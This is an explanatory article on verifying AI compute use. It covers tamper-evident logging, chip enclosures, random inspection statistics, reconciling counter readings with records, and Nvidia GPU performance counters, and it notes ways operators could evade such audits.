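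Each device sends a trusted notary a hash and a timestamp for every log entry. The notary learns when events happened but not what they were, which might reassure a company that regards its training runs as trade secrets. At the end of each hour, the notary combines the hashes into a single value and keeps it with a small amount of checking data. An auditor who later collects the log from the device can repeat the calculation. If the result differs from the notary's value, the checking data show which of the hour's 4,096 slices, each just under a second long, contains the alteration.

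The device also keeps a running hash, which it overwrites after every entry, and sends the latest hash to the notary at the end of each hour. An intruder who deletes unsent entries cannot compute the closing hash for the shorter log, so the deletion can be detected. An operator in control from the start could have saved the earlier hashes, but cannot secretly remove an entry once its hash has reached the notary. Frequent reporting therefore matters more in an adversarial audit than in the setting the design assumes.

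The notary stores about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, however many entries the device makes, or roughly 7 terabytes a year for 100,000 accelerators. A single server with 64 processor cores handled 718,703 entries a second, so it could process about seven entries a second from each of those accelerators.

### Events the counter never saw

When all these checks succeed, the auditor knows that a particular device reported a particular number in answer to a particular request, but not whether the description in a log entry is true. TrInc's device cannot observe the computer it is attached to and signs any hash it receives, so an entry that describes a training run as maintenance still gets a valid signature. A signature also cannot reveal an event that never raised the counter, as with the disconnected odometer.

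Sometimes another party to an event can check that it was logged. In the file-sharing system BitTorrent, users can gain by hiding some of the file pieces they have received. Levin and colleagues changed the software so that receiving a piece raises the user's counter, and the sender supplies nothing more until the receiver signs for that piece. In a test with simulated counters and 23 downloaders, the one downloader that under-reported its pieces took 27 percent longer than the others to get the file. Koisser and Sadeghi offer a similar check. Anyone who deals with a device can get a receipt from the notary proving that the device logged the event, and the receipt remains valid even if the device's log is later destroyed.

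Both remedies depend on a participant in the event whom the operator doesn't control and who wants proof that it happened. A customer who rents an accelerator might be one. But when a company runs an undeclared job on its own chips and the counter misses it, no outside participant is there to ask for a receipt, and the next reading will be too low even though its signature is valid.

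## How physical tampering is made visible

A signature protects a reading only after the count reaches the signing circuit. Before that, a wire carries a signal from the working part of the chip to the counter, the counter raises its total, and memory stores the result. An operator who interrupts the wire gets a low total with a genuine signature. One who alters the memory can undo earlier counts, and one who copies the signing key can sign any number. Physical protection therefore has to cover the counter, its memory, its key and the wire.

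O'Gara and colleagues warn that a system built from secure components is still insecure if someone can interfere with the data passing between them. An attacker might leave every chip intact but disconnect an accelerator's components and reassemble them differently. One defence is component pairing, in which the parts compare identifiers and do not operate with unfamiliar ones. How readings leave the chip also matters. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), the main weakness of today's on-chip counters is that software under the operator's control reads them.

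### Where to draw the boundary

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose flexHEG, which would add a small processor to each accelerator to check how its owner uses it, and would protect both inside an enclosure. They consider enclosures of every size from a single chip to a whole data centre. An attacker would probably need advanced laboratory tools to get past a chip-sized enclosure. An enclosure around a tray or rack is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip, but a single breach exposes every accelerator inside.

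Larger enclosures also need opening more often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest packing spare accelerators into the enclosure so that it can stay shut after a few failures. Otherwise the auditor has to account for each repair. MITRE's *Physical Enclosure Hardening* recommends keeping maintenance records for this kind of equipment.

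Heat is another difficulty, because one Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, and air or liquid has to carry that heat out without leaving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne's ideas include blowing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and sealing the cooling liquid in a loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall.

### Seals and coatings

A seal across a joint is the simplest protection, since it needs no power and an inspector can check it by eye. A hard coating can also reveal tampering. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for commercial security modules, describes one model whose inner module is covered in epoxy resin. The resin makes the electronics harder to reach and shows signs of an attempt to get through it.

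Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with cameras that run all day, as nuclear monitoring does. Most data centres already have the cameras. At each inspection, someone has to tell the original seal from a good copy. Petrie and Aarne report that people with physical access have defeated seals, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) covers how they have defeated trusted processors. Petrie and Aarne still think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

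### Sensors and key erasure

An enclosure with intrusion sensors can react to tampering immediately, without waiting for an inspector. In a common design, a fine conductor runs back and forth through the wall, and a circuit continuously measures its resistance or capacitance. Cutting or drilling the wall changes the measurement. Another design sends radio waves around the inside and measures how they reflect, although Petrie and Aarne note that researchers have tested their example only with metallic probes. Other sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, light or radiation.

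The usual response to tampering is to erase the secret keys, which is called zeroization. A usage counter that has lost its key cannot sign a valid answer to the auditor's next request. An ordinary breakdown looks the same from outside. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any device that misses one.

A harsher response is to disable the chip permanently, for example by burning fuses it needs to run. Petrie and Aarne consider this necessary when the hardware must enforce a rule on future use, because an owner who no longer cares about being discovered could otherwise remove the protection and keep using the chip. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking past use.

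Tamper sensors stop working without power, so O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside the enclosure to cover restarts, shipping and storage. The device must erase its keys before the battery runs out, or an attacker could wait until the sensors lose power and then tamper undetected. Every neglected battery would therefore produce a false alarm. If each device had one false alarm every hundred years on average, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about three a day.

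### Enclosures that generate the key

An enclosure does not need the battery if the device derives its key from the enclosure itself. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences, which nobody can reproduce on purpose. In this version, the device measures the enclosure's electrical properties each time it starts, computes a key from them, and uses that key to decrypt its other secrets. If someone drills through the wall while the power is off, the measurements change and the secrets stay encrypted. Immler and colleagues published a design of this type, B-TREPID, in 2018.

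Computing the key can take seconds, which Petrie and Aarne consider too slow to stop some attacks in progress. O'Gara and colleagues describe a combined design in which the same sensing circuit monitors continuously after start-up and deletes the key if it detects an intrusion. The key is most exposed while it is in use, because it then passes through ordinary circuits. Petrie and Aarne would arrange the enclosure so that nobody could reach those circuits without destroying the PUF.

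Many chips already contain another type of PUF, based on memory cells. It can give the chip a secret key, but it does not protect the wires and components around the chip.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers of security hardware rely on FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are devices or components that hold and use secret keys. The standard has four levels, with increasingly strict physical requirements.

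| Level | Main physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components, with no special protection against tampering |
| 2 | Tamper-evident coatings or seals, or pick-resistant locks on covers and doors |
| 3 | A strong housing, and circuits that erase keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, immediate key erasure, and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures |

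In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four products on sale that reach the top level, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about how its protection works. Nobody had publicly broken the four devices, but Petrie and Aarne were unsure how well they would resist an attack by a state. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes a protected device as large as an entire server, with a Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-2, the earlier version of the standard.

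A certificate covers only the module inside a boundary that its maker defines, and the physical requirements focus on protecting secrets. A certified module could therefore protect a counter's key while the wire carrying the counted event ran outside the boundary. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using Levels 3 and 4 as a model for AI hardware, with additional requirements for high-performance chips and for attacks that infer secrets from signs such as power use. An auditor would also want the certificate to cover the path from the event to the counter.

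### Plans and tests for AI chips

Petrie and Aarne think that a team could adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators with 2 to 10 person-years of work, and that the adapted methods could be in use within one to three years. This would be the smallest of four projects in a programme costing $10 million to $100 million. The team would study how data centres carry out maintenance, choose among seals, locks and cameras, test the best options in realistic conditions, and ideally pay outsiders to try to defeat them. Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their models.

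If the work had started when the report came out in April 2025, the early end of that range would already have passed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) still lists enclosures for accelerators among proposed solutions. In a job notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that the company TamperSec is developing such enclosures and that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. Nobody appears to have published test results for such an enclosure.

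Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a way to recognise a chip without relying on its stored key. They made the processing units of each GPU race to increase a shared number. The order in which the units succeed differs slightly from chip to chip, and a nonce from the auditor changes the conditions of each race. In 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the method identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time from a single run and every time from the better match of two runs.

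Tee and Happel designed the method to verify where a chip is, but it could also expose an operator who extracted a key and used it to answer for a different chip. It would not reveal an altered counter in the right chip. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable through transport and temperature changes, that the fingerprints stay distinct among many more chips, or that an attacker could not simulate a chip fast enough to pass.

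### How much protection is enough

The protection needed depends on the attacker, and Ansari distinguishes three classes. Commercial firms trying to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly attack firmware and software, where existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle stop them. Well-funded groups outside government could also buy equipment for physical attacks, but would use it selectively. For both, Ansari wants protection that makes cheating more expensive than compliance. For states, the third class, Ansari asks only for tamper evidence, as in the nuclear-inspection model.

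Petrie and Aarne add that the need for secrecy limits how many people can take part in tampering. A company would have to rely on a few trusted employees, since any of them might report it. Even so, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens of people. A state could assign hundreds of specialists. If the enclosure were designed under a treaty, the state might also help design it and leave in a weakness that only that state knew about.

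Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts less trust in the device itself. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that they can detect tampering by a highly capable attacker whose full abilities are unknown. Such an attacker can practise on copies in secret and use only the methods that work reliably. Cankaya's design therefore uses seals, device keys and PUFs as layers of defence but never relies on them alone. Cameras, sensors or guards also monitor the building, including who enters and which devices they touch, and inspectors examine a random sample of the equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a recorded talk, similarly proposes tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

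Ansari and Cankaya both accept that a determined state may get into some chips. Ansari's argument works only if the intrusion leaves a mark that lasts until the inspection and that the inspector can recognise. Because no tests on accelerators have been published, Cankaya's extra layers seem justified between rival states. A national regulator checking ordinary companies might manage with seals and surprise visits, because they have less expertise than states and more to fear from their own staff.

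### How many devices to inspect

Cankaya borrows a rule from research on attackers who want to stay hidden: cheating does not pay if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the cost of discovery, is greater than the expected gain. Random inspection lets an auditor calculate that chance. Suppose an operator has *N* devices and has altered *k* of them, and the auditor inspects *n* at random. The probability of finding at least one altered device is

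P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered device.

If 10 of 1,000 devices have been altered, inspecting 100 at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 258 inspections. If the altered share stays the same, a fleet of 100,000 devices needs only slightly more, about 300. But if only one device in 1,000 has been altered, a 95 percent chance of finding it takes 950 inspections. Sampling is therefore better suited to detecting a large hidden training run, which would require altering many accelerators, than the theft of a secret, for which one compromised device may be enough.

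The auditor can also spread inspections over time. Four rounds of 100, each with a fresh random sample, would find at least one of the 10 altered devices 98.6 percent of the time, provided the alterations stayed in place all year. The auditor has to choose the sample and give the operator no time to swap devices. Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator might report altered devices as lost, so if the operator cannot produce a selected device, the auditor should record that as a finding and not substitute another device.

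These figures all assume that an inspector always recognises an altered device. If inspectors recognise only half of the altered devices they examine, a round of 100 inspections succeeds about 40 percent of the time instead of 65, and reaching 95 percent takes about 520 inspections instead of 258. If the alteration leaves no visible trace, even inspecting every device finds nothing.

A broken seal can also have an innocent cause, such as a careless technician. Cankaya warns that a cheat can use such accidents as an excuse, but that an agreement would collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation. The parties should test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agree on steps for investigating a suspicious device until they can tell whether the damage was accidental or deliberate.

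## Finding unauthorised activation by comparing counts with records

When the seals are intact and the signatures are valid, the auditor can compare the count with the operator's records. The comparison is a subtraction:

unexplained count = (second reading − first reading) − declared use − testing and maintenance

Suppose a clinic has a camera in a treatment room and has promised to turn it on only for consultations that patients agree to record. The camera's counter rose from 1,210 on the last evening of February to 1,253 on the last evening of March, an increase of 43. The clinic's log lists 38 recorded consultations and a technician's worksheet lists two tests, which leaves three activations unexplained.

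Someone may have filmed three patients without permission, but there are duller explanations, and the auditor can check most of them against other records.

| Possible innocent cause | Where the auditor can look |
|---|---|
| A technician ran a test and did not write it down | The work order or invoice for the visit |
| The camera froze, and staff restarted it during a consultation | The camera's error log and the recording, which should be in two parts |
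| Staff used this camera for a consultation logged under another room | The other camera's count, which should be too low for its log |
| A consultation took place on the day of a reading, and the log puts it in the wrong month | The exact times of the reading and the consultation |
| The counter rounded up after a power failure | The separate count of starts and the building's power records |
| The counter sometimes adds two instead of one | A bench test in which someone turns the camera on 100 times |

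An activation should count as explained only if a record supports the explanation. Otherwise the clinic could describe any number of activations as forgotten tests.

The difference can also be negative. If the clinic had declared 45 uses and the counter had risen by 43, either the counter missed some activations or the log lists consultations that nobody recorded. Both are worth investigating, because either error can offset unauthorised activations. If three cancelled consultations were left in the log and someone made three secret recordings, the difference would be zero.

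### Voting machines

American election officials have used this method for decades. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Part II. Voting Machine System*, a 1970 statute, defines a protective counter as a built-in device that records the total movement of the machine's lever and cannot be reset. New York's election law, published by the New York State Senate, requires a protective counter that counts every operation since the machine left the factory and a separate public counter that counts the people who vote at each election. Officials can reset the public counter to zero, and the Texas Secretary of State's *Election Advisory No. 2012-03* (2012) tells them to do so before testing. Newer machines that scan paper ballots keep a similar lifetime total, which the *Glossary* (2017) from Carroll County, Maryland, calls the protected count.

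In New York, once the voting machines are ready, their custodians and party representatives certify the protective counter's number in writing and file the certificate with the board of elections, according to the New York State Senate. That number already includes any earlier test ballots, so subtracting it from a later reading excludes them. On election day, inspectors certify the number again, together with the machine's serial number, before the polls open, according to the copy of the statute in the legal database Counsel Stack. Under *California Statutes § 19360 Protective counter*, the precinct board checks that the seal and the counter both match the numbers on the envelope holding the machine's keys. If the envelope lists 18,402 and the counter shows 18,452, someone has operated the machine 50 times since the envelope's number was recorded, even if the public counter is back at zero.

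After the polls close, officials compare the rise in the count with the number of people who signed in. The ACE Project, an online guide to running elections, calls reading the start and finish numbers an integral part of this check. For ballot scanners, the State of Michigan's *Closing the Polls* requires the number of ballots scanned, plus the provisional ballots set aside in envelopes, to equal the number of people on the list of voters. Officials write down any discrepancy. If they left out the provisional ballots, the count would look too low.

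The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia election commissioners probe excessive vote counts* (2012) describes such a comparison citywide. After the May 2011 primary, Adam Lang, a network engineer and Republican activist, compared vote totals with the recorded number of voters. In 83 of the city's 1,687 voting divisions, the machines had more votes than recorded voters. The largest mismatch was 80 votes for mayor against six signatures, which occurred because two divisions shared a polling place and one had used a machine meant for the other. A former supervisor of elections suggested other innocent causes, such as only one member of a couple signing the poll book, or a scanning wand failing to pick up every voter. When the article appeared, the city had explained only the largest mismatch.

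Lang's test was less sensitive because it used vote totals instead of protective-counter readings. Some voters skip a contest, so its total is usually a little below the number of voters. If 100 people sign in and four do not vote for mayor, someone can add four votes for mayor without pushing the total above 100. A protective counter avoids this problem because it rises with every ballot, whichever contests the voter fills in. It still does not show whether the machine credited the right candidate.

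A counter can also fail to advance. In a case review for the Federal Judicial Center, Reagan, Williams and colleagues (2023) describe a 2003 New York town election that a challenger won by 25 votes. There was evidence that one machine's tally had stuck, so it registered only one vote for the incumbent. The incumbent's supporters compared it with another machine at the same location and estimated that 134 votes were missing. In the clinic, an auditor could compare the camera's count with the number of video files or with a neighbouring camera's count.

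### Utility meters

Gas and electricity suppliers bill customers for the rise between two meter readings. The customer has the meter at home and would gain from a low reading, while the supplier would gain from a high one. The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) therefore requires that nobody be able to reset the total while the meter is in use. It must be possible to secure the parts that affect the measurement, and the security measures must provide evidence of any intervention. The customer must also be able to read the display without tools, and that reading determines the price.

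*Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adapts these rules to smart meters but keeps the ban on resetting. It allows gas and electricity meters to show their results on a remote display, as long as the results are traceable to the meter and tampering leaves evidence. Member states must apply the new rules from 10 October 2028.

An electricity meter detects consumption well, even when the customer keeps no records. If a landlord has switched everything off in a flat they believe is empty, any rise in the reading is unexplained. But the total doesn't show who used the electricity or what for, and a customer who runs a cable around the meter can use electricity that it doesn't count.

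### Security keys

W3C's *Web Authentication* (WebAuthn) is a web standard for logging in with a cryptographic key instead of a password. The key may be stored in a small device called a security key, which signs a message at each login. Most security keys have a signature counter that rises each time, and the website can store the latest value. If the next value is not higher, someone may have cloned the device.

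Suppose a thief clones a security key when its counter is at 200 and returns the original unnoticed. The owner logs in three times, so the website stores 203. The clone then presents 201, and the website detects the mismatch. If the thief had logged in first, the owner's login would have caused the mismatch instead. WebAuthn calls such a mismatch "a signal, but not proof" of cloning, since the device may be faulty or the website may have processed two logins in the wrong order.

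The website checks only that the value has risen, not by how much. A device may add any positive amount at each login, and some devices share one counter among all websites, so a jump from 203 to 260 may be normal. The test therefore finds a clone only if the thief and the owner both log in to the same website. If the owner has stopped using the account, the value keeps rising with each of the thief's logins and the test doesn't detect the clone.

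In the blog post *Signature counters* (ImperialViolet, 2023), Adam Langley doubts that the counter helps in practice. He had never heard of one catching an attack. The websites he had seen checking it treated a mismatch as a temporary error, which is pointless because the thief can try again. In the example, the clone would fail at 201, 202 and 203 and get in at 204. Langley argues that a website using the counter has to respond to a mismatch by locking the account and investigating.

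Passkeys are WebAuthn login keys that can be synced between a phone and a laptop. Synced passkeys don't use signature counters, because the current value would have to be kept the same on all the owner's devices. Under WebAuthn, devices without a counter report zero every time, so a website can't use the value to detect cloning. Sharing one counter among several accelerators would create the same synchronisation problem. Giving each chip its own counter and adding up the readings avoids it.

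### Records written to match the reading

A difference of zero proves nothing if the operator wrote the records to match the count. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Congressman and Philadelphia Political Operative Pleads Guilty to Election Fraud* describes how Marie Beren, who ran a polling place in South Philadelphia, cast votes for people who had not come to the polls. She and her accomplices then entered those people in the poll book, and she made sure the number of voters matched the number of ballots on the machines.

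Someone can also raise the count to match the records. According to NBC Philadelphia's *Philly Election Officials Charged With Election Fraud*, prosecutors accused four officials at another polling place of casting extra votes to balance their numbers. A non-resettable counter does not prevent this, since anyone who can use the device can raise the count. This weakness matters when an operator has to prove that it did something, such as running a required number of safety tests.

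The operator should commit to its records before the auditor takes the reading, so that it can't adjust them afterwards. One way is to add a long random string to the log and send the auditor a hash of the result. The random string stops the auditor from guessing the contents of a short log. After the reading, the operator hands over the log and the string, and the auditor checks that they produce the same hash. Any entry added in the meantime would change the hash.

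Committing to the records just before an audit is not enough if the operator can also read the counter. The clinic could see the 1,253, invent three consultations, and then send the hash. Hiding the value from the operator would prevent this, but the operator then couldn't notice a faulty counter or dispute a wrong reading. It is better to commit throughout the month, for example by sending a hash to an outside notary every hour. Anyone who secretly used the camera on a Tuesday night would then have to invent a consultation that same night, with a patient and a time, instead of adding a convenient one at the end of March.

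Beren's accomplices would have passed even this test, because they could enter the false names on election day. An auditor also has to check that the declared uses took place, using evidence that the operator did not write. When Philadelphia investigated its 2011 primary, the election commissioner Al Schmidt found that many signatures in a poll book did not resemble those on file. The clinic's auditor could ask patients whether they had agreed to a recording. If three of the log's 43 entries (41 consultations and two tests) were false, checking 20 at random would find at least one of the three about 86 percent of the time, by the same formula as for random inspections of devices.

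### When it happened and who did it

The clinic's two readings show that the three unexplained activations happened in March, but not exactly when or who was responsible. Daily readings would narrow each activation to a day, and hourly readings to an hour. If each entry in a signed log includes the counter value, the log can narrow an activation to the interval between two entries.

More frequent readings also make it harder for discrepancies to cancel out. A secret recording on the 4th and a cancelled consultation on the 20th give a net discrepancy of zero for the month, but daily readings show +1 on the 4th and −1 on the 20th.

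Once the auditor knows the hours, other records may point to a person. Suppose 30 people have badges for the building and each is there a fifth of the time. If their schedules are unrelated, the chance that a given innocent person was present in all three hours is (1/5)<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 125. A list of everyone present in all three hours would then include only 0.24 innocent people on average, so a single name on it would deserve attention. But colleagues work the same shifts, so the list would usually be longer, and a name on it would only be a reason to ask questions.

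The operator gives up some privacy in return. Hourly counter readings from a camera show when a clinic is busy, and those from accelerators might show when a company starts a large training run. ImperialViolet raises a related concern about security keys that have one counter for all websites, because the sites could compare values and work out that the same person has an account on each. An auditor could limit the disclosure by having the device store its hourly readings and asking for them only if the monthly difference is not zero.

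### How errors in the records hide misuse

An auditor can investigate every discrepancy if there are only 40 activations. With a million, some entries will be missing or duplicated, so the auditor has to tolerate a small difference between the count and the records. Misuse within that tolerance may go unnoticed.

Let *N* be the number of declared uses, *M* the number of undeclared ones, and *E* the net error in the records. *E* is positive if the log omits legitimate uses and negative if it lists uses that never happened. The unexplained count is then

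*U* = *M* + *E*

Suppose the auditor knows that the records are accurate to within a fraction *ε* of *N*, so *E* lies between −*εN* and +*εN*. An honest operator could have an unexplained count as high as *εN*, and the auditor has to accept anything up to that number to avoid a false accusation. A dishonest operator gets the most cover when the log contains too many entries, so that *E* = −*εN*. Misuse then stays within the tolerance as long as *M* − *εN* ≤ *εN*, which means

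*M* ≤ 2*εN*

If the records are accurate to within 1 percent, the limit on how many secret activations can go undetected is 0.8 for 40 declared uses, so even one will show. For a million declared uses, the limit is 20,000.

Statistics can lower the detection limit if the errors are honest, unrelated mistakes. Suppose staff forget to log each of *N* uses with probability *p*. The log will then omit *pN* uses on average, with a standard deviation of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)). For a million uses and a *p* of 1 percent, the average is 10,000 and the standard deviation about 100. If the auditor sets an alarm 1.645 standard deviations above the average, honest mistakes will trigger it 5 percent of the time. To trigger it 95 percent of the time, secret activations must raise the average number of unlogged uses to another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level. The auditor could therefore reliably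 detect as few as about 330 secret activations, instead of 20,000.

That figure depends on knowing *p* precisely. If the true value is 0.9 percent, the auditor subtracts 1,000 too many, which is three times the misuse the test is meant to find. Estimating *p* to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, would require checking about 38,000 activations against an independent source. An operator who knows the auditor's allowance could also record every authorised activation and use the 10,000 supposedly forgotten entries to hide unauthorised ones. EU law addresses a similar problem in devices that convert measured gas volumes. It allows an error of 0.5 percent under reference conditions but forbids exploiting that error or systematically favouring one party.

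Smaller groups and shorter periods make misuse easier to see. WHYY's *Truth, lies and vote fraud in Philadelphia* reports 779 possible extra votes in the city's 2012 primary, and suggests that a mismatch between city and state records may explain most of them. They were spread over 434 divisions, an average of fewer than two in each. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Remarks of United States Attorney William M. McSwain Regarding Election Fraud Charges* reports 27 fraudulent votes at one polling place in 2014, 40 in 2015 and 46 in 2016. Forty-six extra votes would be hard to notice in a citywide difference of 779, but they should stand out in a single division if its poll book has not been falsified.

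The same applies to time. A million declared uses a year is about 2,740 a day, so with records accurate to within 1 percent, daily readings would be sure to reveal 55 secret activations on one day. But they could miss 54 every day, or almost 20,000 over the year. Frequent readings therefore help detect a burst of misuse but do little to detect misuse spread evenly over the year. More accurate records make both easier to detect.

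Operation counts for AI are far larger. At full speed, 100,000 accelerators would perform about 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year. If the operator's records were accurate to within 1 percent, up to 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> undeclared operations could fall within the margin of error, about six times the number at which the EU's extra duties for AI models begin. Compute accounting, which adds up the declared and verified uses of a set of chips, therefore needs very accurate records or a separate way to check the largest jobs. This problem does not arise for chips that should not be running at all. If an operator declares that 5,000 accelerators are in storage, *N* is zero, and any rise in their counts beyond documented tests means someone has switched one on.

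## What AI chips count today and designs for meters the operator cannot reset

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already count most of what an auditor of AI computing would ask about. Ansari, citing a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, lists counters on the H100 for operations, instructions, memory accesses and power consumption. Others measure traffic on NVLink, which connects GPUs directly to each other, and on PCIe, which connects a GPU to the rest of its computer. All of these are performance counters, designed to help engineers tune software.

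A profiler such as Nvidia's Nsight Compute counts the operations in each part of a program, but it slows the program down, so engineers use it only to improve individual runs. For everyday monitoring, data centres can use Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) explains that DCGM reads counters without slowing the work. It can read them ten times a second.

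DCGM reports activity as an average over a window of at most 30 seconds, but an auditor needs a running total. To get one, someone has to save every reading and add them up. If the monitoring software stops for a night, the total leaves out that night's work, and the next morning's readings don't show the gap.

### From tensor activity to an operation count

In a post published on 4 December, Nvidia (2026) explains how to estimate, without knowing anything about a job, how much of a GPU's capacity it uses. Nvidia calls this measure Tensor FLOP Utilization (TFU). Pedersen and colleagues, also at Nvidia, derive it in their paper, where they call it Overall FLOP Utilization.

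The method relies on tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply grids of numbers called matrices. Matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8 percent of the operations in one common type of language-model layer, so a measure of tensor-core work misses very little. The formula is

TFU = tensor activity × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

Tensor activity is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are working. The second factor accounts for the GPU slowing its clock to limit heat and power use, which reduces the number of cycles per second.

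Suppose an H100 runs 16-bit arithmetic for an hour, averaging 40 percent tensor activity and a clock speed of 1,464 MHz.

1. The tensor cores' maximum clock speed is 1,830 MHz, so the clock ratio is 0.8 and TFU is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent.
2. The chip has 132 processing units, each of which can perform 4,096 operations per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, the peak rate is 989.4 trillion operations a second.
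3. The chip therefore averaged 32 percent of that, or about 317 trillion operations a second.
4. Over 3,600 seconds, it performed about 1.14 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

Nvidia needs only the percentage because its readers want to know whether expensive chips are idle. The last two steps convert the percentage into the count an auditor would want.

DCGM reports the clock speed at one instant rather than as an average, which can introduce error. In one test on an H100, the clock speed moved between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz. But the error was small when Pedersen and colleagues took a reading every 30 seconds for 50 minutes on a newer chip, with an uncertainty in TFU of at most 0.22 percentage points.

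The number format matters far more. An H100 performs twice as many operations per cycle in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and half as many in a more precise format called TF32, but tensor activity is the same in each case. The readings in the example could therefore mean 2.28 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in 8-bit or 0.57 × 10<sup>18</sup> in TF32, and an operator who wanted a low count would claim to have used TF32. Nsight Compute can count operations by format, but it slows programs too much for constant use.

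A purpose-built meter could avoid both problems by counting active cycles separately for each format. Multiplying each count by that format's operations per cycle would give the number of operations without needing the clock speed. The meter would also take much longer to fill. A 64-bit counter would last about 319 years if it counted a single processing unit's active cycles, compared with five hours if it counted every operation.

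An operator could hide work from a tensor-core meter by running it on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. Each H100 processing unit can perform only 256 operations per cycle that way, a sixteenth of its 16-bit tensor rate. A training run hidden this way would need about 16 times as many chips or take about 16 times as long.

### How well the counters match developers' figures

Developers usually calculate operation counts with a formula based on the model's design. Pedersen and colleagues compared these counts with the hardware estimate for 608 training jobs on H100s, expressing both as a percentage of the chips' peak rate. The correlation was 0.53, but it rose to 0.78 when they excluded 82 jobs for which the developers' software had used the wrong formula.

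The developers reported 54.27 percent of peak for one of those jobs, which ran on 288 GPUs. That made it look like one of the most efficient in the company, but the counters showed 25.58 percent. The formula was based on parts of the model processing 2,048 numbers at a time, when the model first compressed them to 512. Comparing the reported figure with the counters revealed this large error without anyone having to inspect the model. Here the developers had reported too many operations, but the same comparison could reveal a report of too few.

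After the correction, the reported figure fell to 18.45 percent, well below the hardware's 25.58 percent. Some difference is normal, because the hardware performs operations that the formula leaves out. GPUs divide matrices into tiles and fill any incomplete tile with zeros. If a tile measures 128 in each dimension, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes as many operations as multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which is 7.4 percent more. Developers also often recompute intermediate results to save memory, and standard formulas count only the first computation.

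These differences are large for compute accounting, where even a 1 percent error in a big fleet's records can hide a major training run. For jobs on 768 or more GPUs, the two figures differed by an average of 2 to 12 percent of the developers' figure. An auditor would therefore have to ask operators to declare the operations their hardware performed, including padding and recomputation. This seems possible for at least part of the work, since Pedersen and colleagues could predict the padded count for one family of Nvidia's matrix programs to within 1,000 operations from the matrix sizes and the program's name.

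The auditor would also have to compare individual jobs. The two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points per job, but they averaged 25.1 and 25.0 percent across all 608 jobs because overstated and understated jobs cancelled out.

TFU also shows how far real work falls below a chip's peak rate. An AI-generated summary on Nvidia's post gives an average of 17.2 percent for general language-model training. A counter that rounds up after a power cut by assuming an hour at peak speed would add almost six times the work a chip running at that average would have done in the hour.

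### Who controls the counters

By default, only administrators can use the GPU performance counters, according to Nvidia's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*, but they can give other users access. Nvidia's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains how. These restrictions are a security measure against other users of the same machine. They don't help an auditor, because the administrator works for the operator and runs the software that collects the readings and adds them up. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the user can also reset the counters.

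The operator can also stop the count by fully turning on the H100's confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. Nvidia explains that the chip then disables all its performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. According to an article in ACM Queue, the hardware enforces this. A separate developer mode supports performance debugging, and the chip's attestation report shows when that mode is on.

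An operator could turn on confidential computing to stop the counters and plausibly justify it by pointing to the many customers who want the protection. If Nvidia's newer chips also disable their counters in this mode, stopping them might barely slow the chips. Nvidia measured only a minimal slowdown when it tested a large language model in this mode on Blackwell Ultra chips. A meter built for audits would have to keep counting in this mode without revealing the customer's secrets. Releasing only a daily total might be enough, because it reveals far less about a program than readings taken several times a second.

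### Intel's meter certificate

Intel has sold processors that measured how much their owners used certain features and could report that usage in a certificate. The programme, Intel On Demand, let customers pay to unlock features already built into some Xeon server processors. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* describes two kinds of licence, one paid for once and one charged by metered use. The features included SGX, which creates the protected enclaves discussed earlier, and circuits that speed up data movement and analysis.

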